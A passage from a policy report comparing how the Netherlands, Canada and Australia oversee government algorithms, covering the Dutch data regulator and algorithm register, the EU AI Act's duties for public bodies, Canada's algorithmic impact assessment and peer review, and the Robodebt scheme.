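The AP published its findings in July 2020, after journalists and members of parliament had exposed the scandal. It found three breaches of privacy law. The department had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationality that it should have deleted in 2014, and in 2018 it still held them for 1.4 million people. It had unnecessarily used applicants' nationality to search for organised fraud. It had also used nationality in the risk model, which the AP judged discriminatory. In December 2021 the AP fined the tax authority €2.75 million. In April 2022 it fined the authority another €3.7 million for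 a blacklist that named more than 270,000 people as suspected fraudsters.

Fines affect a tax authority differently than a company, because the money returns to the treasury. They also did not end the AP's scrutiny. According to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), the AP has kept the tax authority under intensified supervision since 2024. The tax authority uses more than a hundred selection models, for instance to pick tax returns for closer review, and in 2025 the AP examined how it justified them. Many of the selection criteria rested on general experience or lacked written reasons. For some models, the tax authority did not know whether a person was involved in the decision. It had carried out a privacy assessment for only a small share of its selection models, though the GDPR usually requires one before such a model goes into use.

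The AP "urgently" requested an improvement plan, which it will follow for several years. In March 2026, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026), a letter to the state secretary for finance, reassessed how the tax authority organises its privacy work. There is a case for this patience, since an order to switch off a hundred models at once would disrupt tax collection. But four years after the first fine, the agency at the centre of the scandal still could not explain many of its selection rules. The AP asked for a plan when it could have forbidden the processing, and that binding power does not help much if the regulator cannot accept the consequences of using it.

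### A coordinator without new powers

The AP took on its coordinating role in January 2023 through a new unit, the algorithm coordination directorate. Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2023), a letter from the junior interior minister to the lower house of parliament, gives the directorate three goals: to spot and analyse risks that cut across sectors, to help supervisors work together, and to develop a shared interpretation of the rules.

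The directorate publishes a national report on algorithms twice a year, surveys other supervisors, advises ministries on new laws and runs consultations. It also does some testing. Before the 2025 parliamentary election, it built voter profiles from the statements in two established voting guides and asked four chatbots which parties suited each profile. The chatbots matched most left-wing profiles with one party and most right-wing profiles with another, and almost never recommended a party in the centre. The AP warned voters and called on the chatbot companies to act.

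The directorate decided not to open its own complaints desk. Experts had warned that citizens already faced a confusing number of desks and often could not tell whether an algorithm had caused their problem, so the directorate set out to map the existing ones. Complaints provide limited evidence in any case. PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* describes a survey for the AP in which nearly two in five respondents did not know that they have a right to human intervention when a machine makes an important decision about them.

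The directorate's budget rose from €1 million in 2023 to €2 million in 2024 and €3 million in 2025, and is €3.6 million a year from 2026. The minister's letter does not include staff numbers, but if each employee costs roughly €120,000 a year, including overheads, €3.6 million would pay for about 30 people. The interior ministry also agreed on the directorate's goals with the AP, so it is more closely involved here than in the AP's privacy investigations.

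None of this came with new enforcement powers. The letter states that other supervisors keep their existing powers, and the AP can still give orders only under laws it already enforced. If the directorate learns that a city's welfare algorithm treats some residents unfairly, it can publish a warning, pass the case to the AP's own privacy investigators or alert another supervisor. Whether anyone then orders the city to stop depends on the investigators' powers and workload. They took up two cases in 2023: a foreign ministry algorithm for visa applications and one that the student finance agency used to look for fraud. But in its annual report for 2024, the AP counted almost 40,000 reports of data breaches and more than 7,500 complaints, and acknowledged that it could do too few investigations on its own initiative and had too little capacity to supervise algorithms and AI.

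Citizens cannot easily make up for gaps in oversight by going to court. Verboeket and van den Brink explain in *Netherlands* (2026) that a person can challenge an individual ruling on a benefit or permit in the administrative courts, but an agency's choice to use an algorithm is not a decision those courts can review. Anyone who wants to stop the system itself has to sue in the civil courts, as campaigners did over SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud. A court in The Hague ruled on that case in 2020.

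### What the AP reported between 2024 and 2026

In its annual report for 2023, the AP warned that public bodies still widely used "ill-considered" algorithms that discriminate, as DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024) reported. Its later reports rate the country's progress on nine points, four of which have stayed poor or become worse. The ratings for early 2025 come from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI- & Algoritmerisico's Nederland*, and those in the other two columns come from the 2026 report.

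| | Early 2025 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and powers for supervising AI | On course | Needs attention | Insufficient progress |
| Technical standards for AI | Insufficient progress | Needs extra attention | Insufficient progress |
| Registration of algorithms | Needs extra attention | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |
| Knowledge of incidents | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress | Insufficient progress |

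The AP put this complaint to the new Dutch government in March 2026. MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026) reports that the AP also found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms. The probation service had done this with OxRec. Companies and agencies will use standards to work out what the AI Act's general wording means for a particular product. About ten standards are due, and only the one on quality management was far enough along for public consultation in autumn 2026.

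The AP has a stake in the first row of the table because it wants the law that would give it new powers and the money to use them. In early 2026 it still had no funding for that year's preparations. However, the government does not dispute the delay, and told parliament in April 2026 that it had accepted missing the EU's deadline to design the supervision carefully.

### The algorithm register

The Dutch government launched its Algorithm Register, a public website, in December 2022. Agencies write their own entries in a standard format, describing what the algorithm does, its category (high-risk AI, other "impactful" algorithms, or the rest), whether it is in use, and which impact assessments they have done. The health inspectorate, for example, lists a decision tree that helps it choose which new care providers to examine first. The inspectorate categorizes the tool as impactful and records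 a privacy assessment.

By June 2026, 513 organisations had joined the Algorithm Register, which held 1,450 descriptions of algorithms, an average of fewer than three per organisation. Joining is voluntary, so the register cannot show how many algorithms the government uses. *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), reported that more than half of municipalities and over three-quarters of independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. Only 5% of entries came with an assessment of fundamental rights. The AP therefore called for compulsory registration by public bodies.

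The ministries' own figures support the call. They counted 370 systems when preparing for the AI Act, but in November 2025 the register held only 232 entries from central government. The gap may be larger, since some of the 232 may not be among the 370. Agencies also tend to register harmless systems. Nearly a fifth of the entries added or changed in the second half of 2025 concerned secure email or tools that black out names in documents, compared with 15% for municipal work in welfare and care. But the police have registered their facial recognition system and the crime-prediction system that the Court of Audit had criticised, and the child protection board has registered a tool that predicts reoffending by young sex offenders.

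In August 2025, the Dutch government acknowledged in its *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025) that progress on registration was insufficient and that this weakened oversight of high-risk uses. Three weeks later, it declined to make registration compulsory for now. Instead, according to Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the government would turn its guidance on algorithms, the Algorithm Framework, into standards that auditors can check, and each agency's leaders would answer to their elected councils for the results. Ministries had also promised to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025.

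The same letter asked the central government's internal auditors, the Auditdienst Rijk, to test whether the entries were complete and of good quality, and announced a second study of whether the framework works in practice. Digital Government, the government's information site, announced the resulting reports on 23 October 2026 as research into what works and what needs improvement. The auditors belong to the finance ministry and work for central government, so this is agency-led oversight and does not cover the municipalities, which supply most of the entries.

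In a position paper for parliament, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) describes a cycle in which elected representatives set the limits, agencies disclose what they use, and audit offices, ombudsmen and journalists investigate and report back. These outsiders need to know that a system exists before they can choose to investigate it. A compulsory register would give them that information, though it would not stop a bad algorithm.

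### What the AI Act requires of public bodies

The AI Act treats most public bodies as "deployers", organisations that use an AI system under their own authority. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, most of which it lists by purpose in an annex. The list includes systems that decide who gets public benefits or has to repay them, assess the risk that someone will offend, examine asylum claims, or help judges apply the law. The Act does not cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

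Article 27 requires public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a listed high-risk system, other than those for critical infrastructure. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm it could do to them, who will oversee it, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. They then send the results to the supervising authority. An agency can start using the system without the authority's approval, so a weak assessment will come to light only if someone at the authority reads it critically.

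The requirement would still change Dutch practice. Parliament had already asked for a human rights assessment of every new high-risk algorithm. The government responded in 2023 by promising that ministries would at least enter new high-risk AI systems in the register, a much lighter task.

Article 49 requires providers to register listed high-risk systems in an EU database. Providers are the organisations that develop a system, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. Public bodies must then register their use of these systems, and under Article 26 they may not use a system that is missing from the database. The AP points out that the Dutch register is broader because it also covers simple rules-based programs that award or reclaim benefits without AI.

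Under **Articles 70 and 74**, every member state must appoint market surveillance authorities, a term from product safety law for the bodies that take dangerous goods off the market. These authorities may demand a system's documentation and the data used to train and test it. They may also see the source code, but only if they need it to judge whether the system complies and other ways of checking have proved insufficient. The Dutch inspectors found OxRec's swapped formulas by reading the code. An authority in their position might have to show that documents and tests were not enough before it could do the same.

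Under Article 79, an authority that finds a system in breach can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. Article 80 lets the authority overrule a provider that has wrongly classed its system as low-risk, and Article 82 lets it act against a system that follows all the rules but still endangers people's rights. These powers address the problem of self-chosen risk labels that the Court of Audit found in its survey, provided the authority learns of the system.

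The Act is stricter with police, migration and border agencies in some ways and looser in others. It bans live facial recognition by police in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, police normally need prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The agencies' supervisor must be a data protection authority or a body with the same guarantees of independence. However, the agencies register their high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database. When an agency builds its own system, the technical documents stay on its premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may read them. Journalists and campaigners cannot check these systems from the outside, so the supervisor's independence is more important.

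**The European Data Protection Supervisor** is the market surveillance authority for the EU's own institutions and agencies, including the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. It already enforces the privacy rules that apply to them. It has no authority over the judicial work of the Court of Justice. It can fine an EU body up to €1.5 million for a banned use of AI and up to €750,000 for most other breaches, compared with the Act's basic maximums of €35 million and €15 million for companies. The European Parliament and the member states' governments jointly appoint the supervisor, so the agencies it supervises have no say in the choice.

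### Which duties already apply

An amending law changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*, a guide by the law firm Cooley, identifies the law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and says it took effect on 27 July, a few days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, explains that the standards and official guidance for these rules were not ready. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms the new date for the listed high-risk uses.

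| Rule | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses, such as manipulation or predicting crime solely from profiling | February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and to disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| New bans on AI that makes intimate images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for listed high-risk systems, including rights assessments and registration | 2 December 2027 |
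| The same duties for systems that public bodies already use by then | 2 August 2030, or earlier if the design changes significantly |

A city with a chatbot on its website therefore has duties under the Act today, while a benefits office with a new scoring model has another year before it must assess the model's effect on rights. Old systems get the longest delay (last row), although their faults can go unnoticed for years, as OxRec's did. Until these dates, the GDPR remains the main law that the AP can use against them.

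Even the AI Act rules already in force lack some of their enforcers. The government explained in Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026) that Dutch authorities will receive their formal task and powers under the Act only when a national implementing law takes effect. Public bodies must obey the Act in the meantime, because EU regulations apply directly.

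### Ten Dutch authorities

The government published the draft of that law, the *Uitvoeringswet verordening artificiële intelligentie*, for consultation in April 2026. It proposes ten market surveillance authorities. Most would supervise AI in the field they already know, and the AP would cover the areas with no obvious supervisor.

| Authority | Proposed field |
|---|---|
| AP | Benefits, police, migration, education, employment, biometrics, elections; most banned uses and transparency duties |
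| Digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) | Critical infrastructure, radio equipment |
| Environment and transport inspectorate | Critical infrastructure, boats, cableways |
| Financial markets authority and the central bank | Financial institutions |
| Food and consumer product authority | Toys, gas appliances, consumer machinery |
| Labour inspectorate | Lifts, pressure equipment, machinery used at work |
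| Health and youth care inspectorate | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | AI used by most courts |
| President of the Council of State's judicial division | AI used by that division |

The AP would thus supervise most of the AI that the state uses to judge its citizens. The draft gives strong powers to the AP and to the authorities for critical infrastructure and finance. Their inspectors could access an AI system under a false identity, order corrections, charge the organisation concerned for their work, and impose fines, including for a missing rights assessment. The article on fines makes no exception for public bodies. To avoid adding burdens, the draft sets no Dutch requirements beyond those in the AI Act, so it does not make entry in the national register compulsory.

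The ten authorities are not equally independent. The AP is legally independent, but for critical infrastructure the draft names two ministers as the authority, and their inspectorates would do the work. A regulator that gives orders to judges could threaten judicial independence, so the draft assigns supervision of the courts' AI to senior figures within the judiciary and does not give them the powers in the enforcement chapter. They therefore could not use that chapter to fine a court that uses an unsafe system or to order it to stop.

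With so many authorities, two could easily interpret the same rule differently, so the AP and the RDI would coordinate, and the RDI would be the contact point. The ten authorities were still working out their costs in April 2026, and the government acknowledged that they might have to drop some existing work to pay for the new work. The government cannot send the bill to parliament until it has found the full funding.

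### Whether a privacy regulator should supervise AI

Critics of the AP's large role fear that a privacy regulator will treat AI mainly as a data issue. The GDPR applies only where an agency processes personal data, and Verboeket and van den Brink conclude that it has limited value as a norm for government algorithms. The childcare benefits scandal shows how this can narrow an investigation. The AP found that the tax authority had used nationality unlawfully, but its remit did not cover the rule that caused most of the harm, under which a small mistake could cost a family a whole year's benefit. The Dutch banks' association, NVB, is also concerned about the number of roles the AP would combine, including market surveillance authority, coordinator and guardian of fundamental rights.

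The government's reply is to make supervision under the AI Act independent of privacy supervision within the AP and equal to it in rank. One board member would be responsible for AI supervision, and the AP could not take a decision under the Act without that member's consent, so privacy lawyers could not outvote the person responsible for AI. The two sides would still share one organisation, and the arrangement does not settle which gets the staff when both need them.

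A better argument for the AP is that data law covers systems that the AI Act does not. The Act's introduction states that systems for the administrative work of tax authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement tools, so many of the tax authority's hundred selection models may fall outside the strictest rules. The three points-based tools for sexual offenders certainly will, because they are not AI. All of these systems process personal data, so the AP can already investigate them under the GDPR. Almost any algorithm that assesses a named citizen also processes personal data, so the objection is stronger for power grids and lifts, which the draft assigns to other authorities.

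The critics have a stronger case on method. A privacy investigator asks whether the agency had a legal basis, recorded its reasons and completed the required assessment. The AP's 2025 lessons from the tax authority cover these matters, but not how often the models pick out people who have done nothing wrong. OxRec could have had perfect paperwork and still applied the wrong formula to each group. The AP will need programmers and statisticians who run the software themselves to find such faults, and it will have to pay them from a budget that the government had not settled when it published the draft.

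## Canada's impact assessment and peer review

In Canada, a federal department that wants to automate decisions must do its own assessment of the system before launch. The rules are in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which new systems have had to follow since April 2020. The secretariat is the civil service staff of the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that manages the government's spending and administration. The department fills in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), and the score determines which safeguards the system needs and whether an outside expert must review it. This is agency-led oversight, because the department does the scoring and picks the expert, and the secretariat oversees compliance.

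### Which systems the directive covers

The directive applies to any system in use that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing benefit applications, admitting people to the country, approving a drug for sale and opening an investigation into someone's conduct. The directive also covers decisions about federal employees.

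The definition is broader than the EU AI Act's in one respect, because it includes simple rules-based programs. It would probably cover the Dutch probation service's points-based tools for sexual offences if Canadian federal officials used them to make such decisions. But the directive does not cover systems still in a test environment. It also exempts the Auditor General, the Privacy Commissioner and other officers who answer to Parliament.

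The government last amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made systems more transparent, gave senior officials more responsibility and strengthened testing and monitoring. The proposals behind them, set out in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), would have departments test for accuracy as well as bias, and record complaints, unexpected effects and every time staff override the system. A senior official would also approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the secretariat before launch.

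### How a department scores its system

The assistant deputy minister who runs the programme, a senior civil servant, is usually responsible for the assessment. A team with knowledge of the service, the law, the data and the software should fill it in. The team consults the department's lawyers and privacy office, completes the questionnaire when design begins, and completes it again before launch to check that the answers match the system they built. The department then publishes the second version on the government's open data website.

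The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about what the department does to manage that risk (mitigation), worth up to 77. The risk points add up to the raw impact score.

Suppose a department wants to use a machine-learning model to predict whether each applicant qualifies for an invented disability benefit, and an official makes the decision. This table uses the real maximums and made-up points for the department.

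| Risk area | What the questions cover | Points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority | 13 | 22 |
| System | What it can do, who developed it, who is accountable | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its results, keeps learning or uses protected characteristics | 10 | 15 |
| Decision | The kind of decision | 3 | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are | 34 | 52 |
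| Data | Personal information, security, measures against bias | 28 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | | **96** | **169** |

The raw score is 57% of the maximum. The tool has four impact levels, and anything from 51% to 75% is Level III, "high impact".

The team then answers the mitigation questions. It gets 6 of 10 points for consulting people and 54 of 67 for its measures on data quality, fair procedure and privacy. The total of 60 is 78% of the maximum. A department that reaches 80% may deduct 15% from its raw score, but this one falls just short, so its score stays at 96.

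Suppose the team consults one more group and gains two points, which raises its mitigation score to 62, or 80.5%. The deduction now applies. The risk score falls from 96 to 81.6, which is 48% of the maximum, and the system drops to Level II, "moderate impact", although the model and the applicants have not changed. The deduction can move any system with a raw score between 87 and 99 from Level III to Level II.

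One reason to give credit for mitigation is that a system with good audit trails and a working appeals process is less dangerous than the same system without them. But a sudden drop at 80% gives a team close to the threshold a strong incentive to find two more points. Most of the questions are also about whether a safeguard exists, which is easier to establish than whether it works.

It is harder to defend the rule that teams must choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, where a low score earns less credit, but not for the risk questions, where a low score indicates less risk. If the team in the example did not know the answers that account for 12 of its 96 points, its raw score would be 84, just under 50%, and the system would be at Level II without any deduction. A department that bought its model from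 a secretive vendor could therefore get a lower risk score than one that had investigated its model thoroughly.

### What each level requires

The table shows the main requirements. The peer review row follows the government's current guide, and the rows below it follow the April 2023 version of the directive.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of maximum score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
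| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts, with separate reports |
| Final decision | The system may decide alone | The system may decide alone | A person | A person |
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice wherever people use the service | The same, plus a public description of how the system works and its training data | As Level III |
| Staff training | None | Written documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof that staff completed them |
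| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board |

Departments also have to explain decisions. For a Level I system, they need only publish a general explanation of common results. When a high-impact system contributes to a refusal, the department must tell the applicant what part the system played, what data it used and the main reasons for the decision.

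Some duties apply at every level. Before launch, the department must have a process for testing the data and the model for bias. Afterwards, it must monitor results on a schedule, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system works. It must also update the assessment when the system changes. The directive lets the department decide how often to monitor and how accurate the system has to be.

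The two extra mitigation points in the example therefore matter a great deal. At Level III, an official must make the final decision on every application, and the deputy head must approve the system. At Level II, the department could let the model refuse people by itself, without the deputy head's approval. Green's evidence shows that a human decision is an imperfect safeguard, but another consultation is an odd reason to remove it.

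The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* place a machine-learning system used by Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit, at Level I, the lowest level. The program uses the system to manage its workload of claims that may need recalculating. The system's raw score was 30, about 18% of the current maximum. Its mitigation score of 29 was far too low for a deduction, but it was already at Level I without one. The assessment lists one safeguard: officers will recalculate a claim if the client asks about it. However, Level I does not require notice, so clients may not know that there is anything to ask about. It also does not require an outside expert to check the score.

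### Who the peer reviewers are

When the directive began, the secretariat had never reviewed AI in this way. Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar, professors featured in the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*, wrote a report that became a main source for the official procedure.

The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lets a department choose reviewers from other government bodies, universities, campaign groups, trade unions or private firms. Reviewers need at least five years' relevant work experience, though the department may accept education in place of some of it. They should work outside the department and have had no part in the project. The guide warns departments against reviewing each other's systems, because each would have a reason to be lenient. It lists payment for the review as a possible conflict of interest, but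 allows fair payment if the department documents it. The department decides whether a conflict is serious enough to rule someone out.

The reviewer first checks the department's answers in the AIA against its documents and confirms the impact level. If the answers are wrong, the review should stop until the department has dealt with them. This is the directive's best protection against a department that scores its system too low, but it applies only from Level II up, so a department that wrongly scores its system at Level I avoids the review that would have caught the mistake.

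The rest of the review covers data quality, fairness, privacy, security, the choice of model and readiness for launch. The guide suggests allowing one to three months. Reviewers may ask for the source code and should have access to the model "where possible", but they do not have to reproduce its results. They might miss a fault like OxRec's swapped formulas if they only read the documents and do not run the software themselves.

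The final report separates major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. The project leader writes a response, and both documents go to the assistant deputy minister, who may reject the recommendations and launch anyway. The department must publish the report before launch. If security, privacy or intellectual property prevents this, the department may instead publish a plain-language summary written in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages departments to publish their response but does not require it, so readers may learn that a reviewer found a serious problem without learning whether anyone fixed it.

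### What happens if a department does not comply

The government's *DADM 3rd Review Phase 2 Consultation Deck* (2023) calls the requirements of a Treasury Board directive mandatory for federal organisations, but they are internal rules. In *Directive*, a French-language legal article that uses the Directive on Automated Decision-Making as its example, Mabkhout writes that such instruments lack a truly binding legal status. A department that ignores the directive disobeys the Treasury Board but does not automatically break a law that a citizen can enforce.

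The 2023 version allowed the Treasury Board to impose any measure under the Financial Administration Act that it considers appropriate, and referred to a separate framework of consequences for institutions and individuals. It set no fixed penalty for launching a system without an assessment and did not provide for an automatic shutdown. The 2024 proposals left this passage out. The omission does not necessarily weaken the Treasury Board's powers, which come from the Act, but it makes the consequences harder for officials to find.

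The directive is firmer on access to vendors' software. If a department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to test it, and to let outsiders test it, for an audit, investigation or court case. The Auditor General or the Privacy Commissioner would need such access to examine a system seriously. Departments do not need approval from either for an AIA, but the government's privacy policy requires them to notify the commissioner of planned systems that may affect people's privacy.

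### What the AI register shows

Canada did not have an official list of federal AI systems until November 2025. Before that, Global News reported, Joanna Redden of Western University had compiled a database showing hundreds of uses. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) announced a register covering 42 institutions. Its 409 entries range from early research to systems in full use. Officials assembled it from existing sources, including algorithmic impact assessments, freedom of information requests and answers to parliamentary questions, and called it an early version for public comment.

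The register cannot be used to calculate what share of the systems that need a published impact assessment have one. Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data website "and some are". The register does not link to them, and its columns do not record a system's impact level or whether the directive applies to it. A system without a published assessment may violate the directive, or it may be an experiment or a translation tool that does not need one.

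Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. Internal systems can still need an assessment. The directive covers an immigration officer's tool for sorting visa applications, for example, because it helps to decide someone's case. Some public systems, such as a chatbot that gives opening hours, don't need an assessment because they make no decision about anyone.

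Das and colleagues studied the register's descriptions of the systems but did not test the systems. They found that the entries cover technical capabilities and expected efficiency gains but include little about the judgement and training that staff need, or about how uncertain the results are. They argue that the register therefore presents AI as reliable equipment, even though some of it produces decisions that people might want to contest. This is a practical problem for a refused applicant, who cannot learn how often officers follow a model from an entry that describes its role as "supports".

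During the directive's third review in 2022 and 2023, stakeholders asked for open data on whether institutions comply, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. They also asked for a peer review framework, which they got in January 2025. The secretariat left the question of how the AIA calculates its scores to a later review. A short public table with each system's name, impact level, date of assessment and peer review would show whether institutions comply. The secretariat is the obvious body to publish it because it oversees compliance.

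### Should departments score themselves?

Departments have good reasons to do the first assessment. Most of the 106 questions concern the system's purpose, its legal basis, its data and the people it serves, and an outsider would have to ask the project team for the answers. The directive also makes a senior official responsible for the result, which reduces one of the risks Green raised, that only the staff who use the system will be blamed.

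A department's knowledge of its system is a reason for it to supply the answers, but it doesn't justify letting the department choose who checks them. Taxpayers know their own income best, but they don't choose their tax inspector. A department that scores its system higher gives itself more work, so it has an incentive to score it low. The Dutch Court of Audit saw the same incentive in risk labels under the AI Act. The Government of Canada invites teams to use its online questionnaire, the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, as many times as they need. Repeated use helps honest teams improve a design, but it also shows any team which answers would lower the impact level.

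The argument that departments remain answerable depends on who can question them. Publication lets a journalist or a member of parliament compare a department's answers with what the system does, but only if the assessment is online and they know which system to look for. At Level I, they will have no peer review to consult. The secretariat can ask for evidence. Under the 2024 proposals, it would also receive a summary before each launch, but the department itself would approve that summary, so it is unlikely to expose a wrong score.

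The secretariat could remove most of the problem by assigning the reviewers and having an expert check a random sample of Level I scores. Departments would still do the assessment themselves. Assigning reviewers would not need a new institution, because the guide already lets a department send its system to an advisory board chosen by the secretariat, a little like Australia's central committees. For now, the department decides whether to do so.

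The secretariat is also in an awkward position because it both promotes and oversees AI. One of its officials told Global Relay, a company that publishes on regulatory compliance, that the aim was to "enable and accelerate" the government's adoption of AI and to address the risks. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for its minister, lists removing policy barriers to AI among the government's plans. It also describes AI used to look for possible abuse of old-age pensions and to speed up routine work permit applications. A wrong score in these uses could affect many people.

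The pressure to adopt AI is growing. *Feds to spend $1 billion on digital transformation of public service* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the government will spend $1 billion to bring AI into departments while cutting the public service by 10% by 2029. *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026) describes a new agency the government is setting up, Digital Transformation Canada, which will take over selected functions from the secretariat. If oversight of the directive moves there too, the officials who check the assessments will work for the agency whose mission is to deliver the systems. Departments will also have to complete more assessments with fewer staff.

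## Australia's AI review committees

Australia's federal government and the state of New South Wales have each set up a standing committee to review risky AI systems, whereas a Canadian department chooses the experts who review its AI. Neither Australian committee can order an agency to change anything. Much of the pressure for outside review came from Robodebt, a federal scheme that used a faulty calculation to demand money back from welfare recipients.

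### How Robodebt turned annual income into debts

Under Australian law, the welfare payments covered by the Robodebt scheme depend on what a person actually earns in each fortnight, so that help arrives when income stops. The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt explained how the scheme departed from this rule in an overview reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, compared the income people had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department told the person to explain online. If the person did not reply, or simply confirmed the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which could be the whole financial year, and treated the average as the person's real income in every fortnight.

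Mia, an invented claimant, earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year. For the other half, she earned nothing and received a benefit of $500 a fortnight. The rules in this example let her earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and cut the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar above that, so she was entitled to every payment. But her employer reported $26,000 for the year, which the system averaged to $1,000 for each of 26 fortnights. On that income, her benefit would have been only $50, so the system calculated an overpayment of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights she was out of work. Her debt was $5,850, or $6,435 with the scheme's 10% penalty.

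For years the department had compared tax and welfare records only to decide which cases to investigate. Staff picked about 20,000 files a year, contacted the person and asked the employer for details if necessary. Robodebt was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible, and the person now had to disprove the debt. People needed payslips from up to five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. The letters deliberately left out the phone number of the team responsible so that people would respond online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so officials could have predicted that averaging would decide most cases.

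The Robodebt scheme raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The government collected only part of this. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

### The warnings and the failed checks

Officials knew about the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. Separate policy advice warned that it could produce wrong debts. In February 2015, officials told two ministers that the scheme would need new legislation. By 3 March, the proposal for cabinet stated that no legislation was needed and that income would be assessed in the same way as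 before. The Royal Commission found that the second statement was false. Cabinet approved the scheme as part of a package that the government expected to save $1.7 billion over five years.

Outside bodies did not stop Robodebt either. The commission named four that had been ineffective, including the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which handles privacy and freedom of information. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during a 2017 investigation, as independent MP Kate Chaney recounts in *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026). This partly explains the Ombudsman's failure. An overseer is much harder to deceive in this way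 if they read an agency's legal advice themselves instead of relying on the agency's account of it.

*Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* records that the government stopped using income averages as the sole basis for debts in November 2019. The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful that year.

### The oversight body that Australia still lacks

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) made 57 recommendations, including a legal framework for automated decisions and a new or expanded body with the power to "monitor and audit" their technical quality and fairness (iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). The government accepted the recommendation for an oversight body but committed only to "considering" such a body (iTnews, *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*).

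Three years later, the body still did not exist. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025), the department was still considering a framework in August 2025, after a public consultation. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing one in July 2026. In September 2026, Chaney introduced a bill to carry out both recommendations, telling parliament that the government had implemented neither. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would mainly require agencies to disclose where they automate decisions, let people override high-risk decisions, and give anyone affected a right to a quick review.

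Aged care shows how the delay has harmed people. In November 2025, the federal health department made the Integrated Assessment Tool compulsory. Assessors interview an older person and enter the answers, and the tool sets the person's level of funding. Assessors could not override it. Many people who asked for a new assessment because their health had declined were placed on lower support, and iTnews reports that the department had received 834 requests for internal review by mid-2026. In October 2026, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* reports that the government expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027, fourteen months after the tool became compulsory. The Ombudsman's work was useful, but it came only after people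 had complained, and the Ombudsman cannot order a department to change its software.

### The New South Wales committee

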